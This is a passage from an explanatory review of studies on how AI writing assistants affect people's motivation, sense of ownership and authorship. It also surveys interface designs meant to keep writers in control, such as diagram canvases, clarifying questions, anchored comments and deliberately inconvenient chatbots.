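Wu and colleagues summarise the results in *Research*, an article they wrote for a business magazine that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted. When people went from working with AI to doing a different task alone, their intrinsic motivation, or interest in doing the work for its own sake, fell by an average of 11%, and their boredom rose by an average of 20%. Both stayed about the same for people who worked alone on both tasks.

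People's sense of control moved in the other direction. It was lower while they worked with the AI and recovered when they worked alone. This fits poorly with the researchers' explanation, which treats control as a key part of intrinsic motivation. If losing control had been the main problem, regaining it should have made people more motivated.

A simpler explanation is that writing an email by hand feels more tedious just after a chatbot has produced one in seconds. The comparison of active and passive use fits this explanation. Penn State reports that people who pasted the AI's answers enjoyed the first task more than those who wrote by hand and were more satisfied with the result, with gains of up to 29%, although they felt less ownership.

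Everyone then did a second task by hand, and both ratings dropped sharply among the people who had been pasting. Their satisfaction with the result was 21% lower than that of people who had written by hand from the start. Those who had used the AI to develop their own ideas largely avoided this drop.

The pasting group also remained less confident and still found the work less meaningful. Yin suggests that these people had seen that the AI could do the task and felt they weren't needed. That would be a more lasting problem than contrast, but the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so the results can't show how people feel the next day or after a year of using AI.

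It's also risky to apply these findings to fiction. Few people write performance reviews for pleasure, so the participants may have had little enjoyment to lose. A novelist who returns to her own draft after an hour with a chatbot might find the slower pace boring, or she might find it a relief.

### Whether AI-assisted work contains less love

In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) instead asked people about creative work they had already made in their own lives. The three studies included 651 people in the US and the UK, all of whom used AI at least twice a week. Each person recalled one work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and rated both.

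In the second study, 250 people in the UK rated statements such as "It contains love" from 1 to 7, with averages of 5.60 for solo work and 3.92 for AI-assisted work. They also said they had felt more authentic while making the solo work (6.21 against 4.97). They reported more guilt, shame and disgust about the AI-assisted work, but very little of each, with all three ratings averaging below 2.

According to the paper's subtitle, AI use "reduces" authenticity and love, but recalled examples can't show that AI caused the difference, because nobody assigned people to use AI for one work and not the other. Someone might paint her daughter's portrait by hand and use AI for a jumble sale flyer, and the flyer would contain less love however she made it. The recalled works did differ in kind. In the second study, 59 of the solo works were crafts, hobbies or DIY projects, compared with 25 of the AI-assisted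 ones.

Carson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the method because they doubted that an experimental task would stir such personal feelings. That worry is reasonable, and it applies to the 11-minute article about pizza. But by not running an experiment, they gave up the random assignment that would have shown whether AI caused the difference.

Carson and colleagues' data also offer weak evidence that the choice of work matters. The correlation between how central the AI had been and how authentic people felt was only −0.13, so one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. If AI itself makes people feel less authentic, they should feel much less authentic when it does most of the work. The researchers conclude that any amount of AI seems to weaken authenticity, but the weak correlation is just as easy to explain if people tend to use AI for projects they care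 less about.

They then used mediation analysis to test whether love explains the gap in authenticity. This method splits a difference into a part that runs through a third factor and a part that doesn't:

1. Solo work scored 1.68 points higher for love than AI-assisted work.
2. People with a bigger gap in love also had a bigger gap in authenticity, by about 0.4 points for each point of love.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.68 points, the part that runs through love.
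4. The whole gap in authenticity was 1.24 points, so love accounts for about 55% of it and 0.56 points are left over.

Love accounted for more of the gap than effort, quality, uniqueness or how expensive the work seemed, even in an analysis that included all five, so "love" means something different from effort. But the results would look the same if the influence ran the other way. A painter who felt like herself while painting may conclude afterwards that she put love into the picture. Or she may be fond of the picture and rate it highly on everything.

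Carson and colleagues tried to settle this in their third study by changing how much love people saw in their own work. Before rating their solo work, half of the 200 participants described the parts they had felt passionate about, and the other half described the parts they hadn't. This didn't significantly change ratings of love, which averaged 5.97 in the first group and 5.64 in the second, and authenticity was almost identical (6.19 and 6.10).

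The researchers suggest that love for one's own work may be hard to change. A short passage and a writing prompt may also not be enough to change how somebody feels about a quilt that took her all winter. Love hardly changed, so the study couldn't test whether love affects authenticity.

When Carson and colleagues statistically controlled for how much effort people in the second study thought they had made, the gaps in love and authenticity remained, but the gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared. People may have been less motivated with AI mainly because they put less effort into those projects, or they may have put in less effort because they weren't very motivated.

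### Hearing that an AI did the work

Some of these differences could come from people's attitudes to AI rather than their experience of using it. Carson and colleagues raise this possibility because the US and the UK are both fairly sceptical about AI. Someone who thinks AI art is soulless may rate her own AI-assisted picture accordingly.

Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, isolated the effect of telling people that AI wrote something. They told 1,511 people in the US and 2,117 in the Netherlands about a public health campaign to get people to drink more water, and asked them to rate three slogans for it. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half the participants were told that an AI system had written them and the other half that a human professional had. At the end, participants could offer a slogan of their own.

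The AI label made the task feel less meaningful, but only by 0.07 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard about a human would have found the task more meaningful about 52% of the time.

The effect on behaviour was larger. People were 3.4 percentage points less likely to contribute a slogan if they thought an AI had written the others. Only about 26% of all participants contributed one, so this is a relative fall of 13%, and it came mainly from the Dutch sample. Contributions fell even though people rated the slogans lower when they thought an AI had written them, which ought to have given them more reason to offer something better.

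Nikolova and colleagues note that an earlier study by Abel and Johnson found the opposite, that an AI label led people to put more effort into a follow-up task. But that task involved reading, so the effect may depend on whether people have to create something.

The participants in the slogan experiment never worked with an AI, as a Brookings article points out. They judged finished text and believed what the researchers told them about its source. The experiment can't show how delegating a slogan affects a copywriter. It does show that a person can become slightly less willing to contribute without delegating anything, and the results of studies in which people use AI may partly reflect this effect too.

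### What people get in return

People who feel less ownership of their writing don't necessarily want to stop using AI. Joshi and Vogel describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people wrote essays and stories with an AI as either the main writer or the editor. They felt less ownership when the AI was the main writer, but they were still willing to give up some of their payment for its help.

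Some people also enjoy something like company when they work with a model. In the experiment by Hosanagar and Ahn, students who worked with ChatGPT from start to finish valued what they called a "true partnership". They liked going back and forth over individual paragraphs while still deciding where the story went. They were about as satisfied as students who had planned their stories alone, so sharing the early decisions didn't seem to spoil the experience.

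For some writers, the experiments may also use the wrong comparison. They mostly compare working with AI to writing alone, in sessions where everyone has to finish something. At home, a writer who is stuck can stop for a month. She may feel less ownership of a story she wrote with a chatbot than of one she wrote alone, but if she was never going to finish a story alone, she hasn't lost much. She may even have started to enjoy writing again. Ines was stuck on the ferry story when she asked for the plot, and without it she might not have had a story to put her name to.

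## Interfaces that keep the user in the lead

Ines gave up control of her plot by typing "ok, go on" in a chat window. A different program might have made that harder, or at least more noticeable. To design one, researchers have to decide what makes writers lose control. A chatbot could tackle the whole problem in one reply, fill in details nobody mentioned, rewrite more than the writer wanted, or write sentences that don't sound like hers. Researchers have built and tried out a program for each of these explanations.

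### Small tasks on a diagram

Wan and colleagues, who designed Polymind, thought chat was poorly suited to prewriting. With a chatbot, writers have to leave their diagram, explain their ideas and retype a prompt for each kind of help they want.

In Polymind, writers put keywords, concepts and notes on a canvas and connect them with lines. GPT-4 works on these items through six ready-made tasks, such as brainstorming related words or continuing a passage. Writers can edit the tasks, add their own, and make each one reactive or proactive. Reactive tasks run only when the writer clicks on them, while proactive tasks run automatically every few seconds. Proactive results stay hidden behind a small notification until the writer opens them and accepts or discards each one.

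In a proactive task, the program has to guess which item the writer is thinking about. It scores each item as log₂(2D/W), where D is the item's distance from the mouse cursor and W is its width, so near or wide items get low scores. Wan and colleagues want the program to favour those items, but their printed formula makes an item's chance of selection proportional to its score. If two items are each 100 pixels wide, and one is 100 pixels from the cursor and the other 400, their scores are 1 and 3, so the program would pick the farther one three times out of four. This may just be a mistake in the paper, but a program that worked this way would keep offering ideas about things the writer had moved on from.

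Ten non-expert writers tried Polymind and ChatGPT. When they used ChatGPT, they had a plain version of Polymind's canvas for notes. With each program, they spent 12 minutes thinking of storylines and 12 minutes outlining their favourite. Almost all said that Polymind put them in charge, whereas ChatGPT guided them. One writer felt confined by ChatGPT's ideas after reading them and struggled to come up with others, which sounds like fixation.

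The other results were less encouraging. People produced a median of three storylines with either program. They rated Polymind somewhat higher for supporting their creativity, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Two experienced writers judged the outlines on a series of pass-or-fail tests. ChatGPT outlines passed an average of 5.7 tests and Polymind outlines 4, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.23). The judges noticed little difference in quality except that the Polymind outlines were shorter and less detailed. One judge liked a ChatGPT outline until she discovered that its story came from *The Vampire Diaries*.

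Three of the ten writers preferred ChatGPT. Two found Polymind's tasks demanding to set up, and the third complained that Polymind generated "only little by little". One of the three also found the proactive tasks intrusive. The other nine writers left their main tasks proactive, although some didn't want interruptions while they were thinking.

Polymind also lets a writer hand over much of the work. One participant used a proactive task to turn a few keywords into whole stories and another task to summarise them, so that he wouldn't have to read them. He managed the process while the model supplied the storylines. People felt more in charge with Polymind, but Wan and colleagues didn't count how many of the final ideas came from the model, so their evaluation doesn't show that people contributed more.

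### Correcting the model's assumptions

A prompt always leaves things out. Someone who asks for a picture of a cat hosting a party for its bunny friends probably hasn't said whether the party is indoors. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) argue that people lose control when a model settles such details silently and then presents a polished result. They then edit what they were given instead of working out what they wanted.

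Wang and Pushkarna, who work at Google DeepMind, built a program called the Proactive Co-Creator, which adds a stage before it generates an image, story or video:

1. The user types a prompt and chooses how freely the program may add to it. On the lowest setting it keeps to what the prompt mentions, while on the highest it might add a disco ball to the party.
2. The program asks three questions about things the prompt left unclear. Each comes with three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the model.
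3. The program draws a "belief graph", a diagram of the things in the scene and the relationships between them. Solid borders mark what the user mentioned and dashed borders mark what the model inferred. The user can edit any of it, for example by removing a patio or changing the cat's breed.
4. The program writes a new prompt that includes the user's answers and edits, which the user can check before generating anything.

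The name "belief graph" slightly overstates what the graph represents. Google's Gemini model writes the graph as a description of the scene, and the user's edits reach the image generator as text in the new prompt. The generator can still make assumptions that never appeared in the graph.

The evidence for the Co-Creator comes from a design probe, in which researchers give people a prototype to see how they react and to find ideas worth testing. Eight people from the researchers' institution used it for 30 minutes, and there was no comparison group. They rated its effect on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change. The averages were 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship, meaning willingness to take public credit. All eight said the questions gave them a greater sense of agency than their usual AI tools did, but they were comparing from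 memory.

Two participants named the belief graph the most useful feature, and four named it the least useful. One participant felt no ownership of the result because the program had offered options at every step. By the end, they no longer knew whether it was what they had wanted.

The Co-Creator's questions come with answers, so they may share some weaknesses of the ready-made suggestions that Maier and colleagues tested. Wang and Pushkarna suspect that the program will preserve ownership better for people who already have an idea than for people who are still looking for one.

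### Comments attached to the text

Polymind and the Co-Creator deal with the stage when a writer is most likely to give up the core idea, but the evidence for them is mainly about how users felt. The evidence about users' behaviour is better for a program that helps people revise a finished draft.

In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) suspected that chat encourages people to replace more text than necessary, because its advice isn't attached to any particular passage. Their program puts the advice in comments on a Word document. The writer asks about the whole text, for example where the verb tenses clash, and GPT-4o returns comments along with the exact words each one applies to. If those words appear more than once, the program adds the surrounding sentence or paragraph until only one place matches. It discards any comment whose quoted words aren't in the document.

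Twenty-two students each revised four short essays, two with the comments and two with a chat window. With each interface, they made local edits (grammar, word choice and style) to one essay and global edits (structure and argument) to the other.

| | Chat | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, local edits | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, global edits | 186 | 69 |
| Share of the essay changed, local edits | 22.5% | 6.8% |
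| Agreement with "I am the main contributor" | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Feeling of control | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 51.8 | 80.7 |
| Effort (0–100) | 41.4 | 73.0 |

The first three rows come from recordings of what students did, so the comments changed students' behaviour as well as their feelings. One student said of the chat version, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." For global edits, the share of the essay that changed didn't differ significantly between the two interfaces. Students pasted far fewer words at a time with the comments, so they probably typed more of those changes themselves.

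But the difference may have come from the length of the comments rather than their position. The chat replies averaged 302 words and the comments 29, so nobody could have pasted 199 words from a typical comment. A chatbot that made one short suggestion at a time might have worked just as well.

Changing less of an essay isn't always better, because students may have left mistakes in. Lou and colleagues conclude that the revisions were of comparable quality, but the only measure of quality they report is students' ratings of their own performance. The students were also revising somebody else's essays, and people revising their own stories might be more careful about pasting in the first place.

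Several students said the comments felt like getting feedback from a classmate or a friend. As in the story-outlining study at Tsinghua, the help that seemed more like another person's also left people with more of the work.

### Suggestions that sound like the writer

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested whether people keep more of a sense of authorship when the model writes in their style. Their editor already has safeguards: GPT-4o suggests text only when the writer clicks a button, offers at most one sentence at a time, and shows the suggestion in grey until the writer accepts it.

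The 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a persona the program presented as a style and tone coach. Half of them also gave the program a sample of their writing, which it used to adapt its suggestions in the second and third tasks.

| | Proposal, compared with email | Cover letter, compared with email | Adapting to the writer's style |
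|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
| Mental workload (1–7) | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05 |
| Rated quality (1–7) | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Share of the text from AI | +31 points | +28 points | +5 points |

Ownership fell by about a point even with all the safeguards in place. It might have fallen further without them, but every AI task had them, so the experiment can't show whether they help. Zhang and colleagues still recommend the safeguards as design patterns and acknowledge that the evidence for them comes partly from earlier research.

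The experiment also can't show whether Emma made a difference, because she appeared only in the cover letter task. A cover letter is about the writer's own career, so it may feel more personal than a proposal, no matter who helps write it.

The effect of adapting to a writer's style is better supported, because the researchers assigned people to that group at random. It increased both people's sense of ownership and the amount of text they took from the model. Zhang and colleagues welcome this combination, since a suggestion in the writer's own voice may help her say what she already meant. But it's awkward for designers who want to keep writers in the lead, because people felt the text was more theirs when they had written less of it. If writers notice they are handing over too much when a phrase sounds unfamiliar, good imitation could keep them from noticing.

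Some of the increase in ownership may come from providing a writing sample rather than from the style of the suggestions. Only the adapted group had to provide one, and doing so may have made them feel more involved. A fairer test would collect a sample from everyone and base half the suggestions on a stranger's.

### Is the chat window to blame?

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that chat creates an illusion of high user agency. Users seem to have a lot of control because they can type anything and regenerate any answer they dislike. But a chatbot usually gives a single answer, without showing which alternatives it left out or why. Chatbots also tend to end by offering a choice of next steps, which makes users feel they are directing the conversation while drawing their attention away from whether the last answer was any good. Users who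 want to challenge that answer have to work out how to prompt for something different.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend more use of sliders, editors and other controls that let people see how the output changes, with conversation as an optional extra. They also suggest improving chatbots, for instance by having them offer several perspectives on questions without one right answer. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment and is mostly about information and advice. Much of it still applies to Ines, who got one explanation for the dead man and no sign that there were others.

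Some evidence from creative work supports the argument. In *Do Conversational Interfaces Limit Creativity?* (2025), participants reported having more ideas with a visual graph than with chat. One said the conversational format had primed them to ask questions instead of working on creative ideas. The argument also fits the behavior of the students who pasted in whole essays from the chat version of AnchoredAI.

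However, other interfaces can create the same illusion. Autowrite's unconnected sliders did so for some of the people Carrera and colleagues studied. One user of the Proactive Co-Creator felt steered by its multiple-choice answers, and Ghosh and colleagues say chatbots steer people in a similar way by offering a choice of next steps.

*PromptCanvas* (2025) describes a program that replaces chat with movable widgets, each controlling one aspect of a text, such as its tone or a plot twist. The model suggests widgets and values for them, and users can edit these or make their own. Eighteen people rated it 82 for creativity support, compared with 62 for a chat interface, and 89% said they had explored a wider range of ideas with it. Several said the widgets gave them more control. But one participant liked the suggestions because "I don't need to think on my own, I can look there and compare."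 Another added a political storyline to a story about robots and said they couldn't have thought of it without the widgets. They may have enjoyed this more than using a chatbot, but the model was still supplying ideas.

Chat can also leave people with more of the work if designers change its rules. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six chatbots that were deliberately inconvenient:

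- One required a prompt of at least 20 words and gave a reply about half as long as the prompt, or shorter.
- One made people draft their own answer before it replied.
- One showed its reply only while people held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys, which kept both hands busy.
- One showed its reply for 15 seconds at a time and blocked copying.
- One replied in a single sentence.
- One replied only with questions.

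All six led the 24 participants to feel more ownership of short pieces of writing than an ordinary chatbot did. People were still using a chat window, so conversation itself can't be the whole problem. The problem is more likely that a reply can be so complete that the user has nothing left to do, which can also happen with a widget or a diagram.

Conversation also has advantages. Ghosh and colleagues accept that it helps some people with disabilities, language learners and others who struggle with conventional interfaces. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026) notes that people can express almost anything in a prompt without learning a new program, although they often settle on a few ideas too early and find it hard to put a creative intention into words. In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026), people used sketches to guide an AI, and several missed being able to talk to it because without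 conversation it felt like a tool rather than a collaborator. Some wanted it to ask them what they meant, which would be a way for conversation to keep the user in the lead.

People aren't always attached to chat. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), a model built a small interactive interface for each request, and users preferred these to chat replies 73% of the time in general conversations. The few who preferred chat said it was familiar.

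### What it costs to stay in the lead

The clearest drawback is the extra effort, as it was with the questions that Maier and colleagues tested. Mental demand was 29 points higher with AnchoredAI's comments than with chat, and all six of Chen and Gero's chatbots increased both workload and the time people took.

Lou and colleagues call the extra effort a "desirable difficulty", a term from psychology for an obstacle that makes people process something more deeply and learn it better. Several of their students said they had thought harder about the changes. But the researchers didn't test whether anyone learned to revise better, so it's too early to call the difficulty desirable in that sense.

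Chen and Gero found that their restrictions helped when they kept people working on the text, but got in the way when people had to concentrate on following the rule or operating the interface. The same restriction could do either, depending on the person's goal. A minimum prompt length might help Ines explain what her story is about, but would be a nuisance when she only wants to know how a ferry crew counts passengers.

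Interruptions are a separate problem. The Co-Creator's questions come before it generates anything, when a writer may least want to answer them. One participant said that its notifications took them out of a creative mindset and made them think about the process instead of the thing they were making. A human-like cursor or a proactive task on a diagram can have a similar effect. Polymind's switch is a sensible compromise because it lets writers decide which tasks may interrupt them.

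It's also unclear whether people would put up with the extra effort outside a study, where an ordinary chatbot is always available. One student preferred the idea of submitting work they had revised with AnchoredAI's comments, but said chat "definitely saves time". The best evidence comes from PromptCanvas, which ten people used on their own for two weeks. They still rated it highly (80 for creativity support), but the researchers had asked them to use it, and its widgets were meant to make prompting easier.

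Some people want the model to lead. In the Polymind evaluation, participants who had no ideas generally didn't mind following ChatGPT, even though they felt the results weren't theirs. Wan and colleagues suggest that AI could lead divergent thinking while the user leads convergent thinking. That would suit someone who is stuck, but it would also let the model lead at the stage where a story gets its core idea.

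If the Co-Creator had shown Ines the question of why the dead man was on the ferry, she might well have pressed "You Decide", because she was stuck and wanted to know the answer. But she would have seen a few other possible answers first, and pressing the button would have handed over only that decision. When she typed "ok, go on", she let the chatbot plan every scene without seeing the decisions involved.
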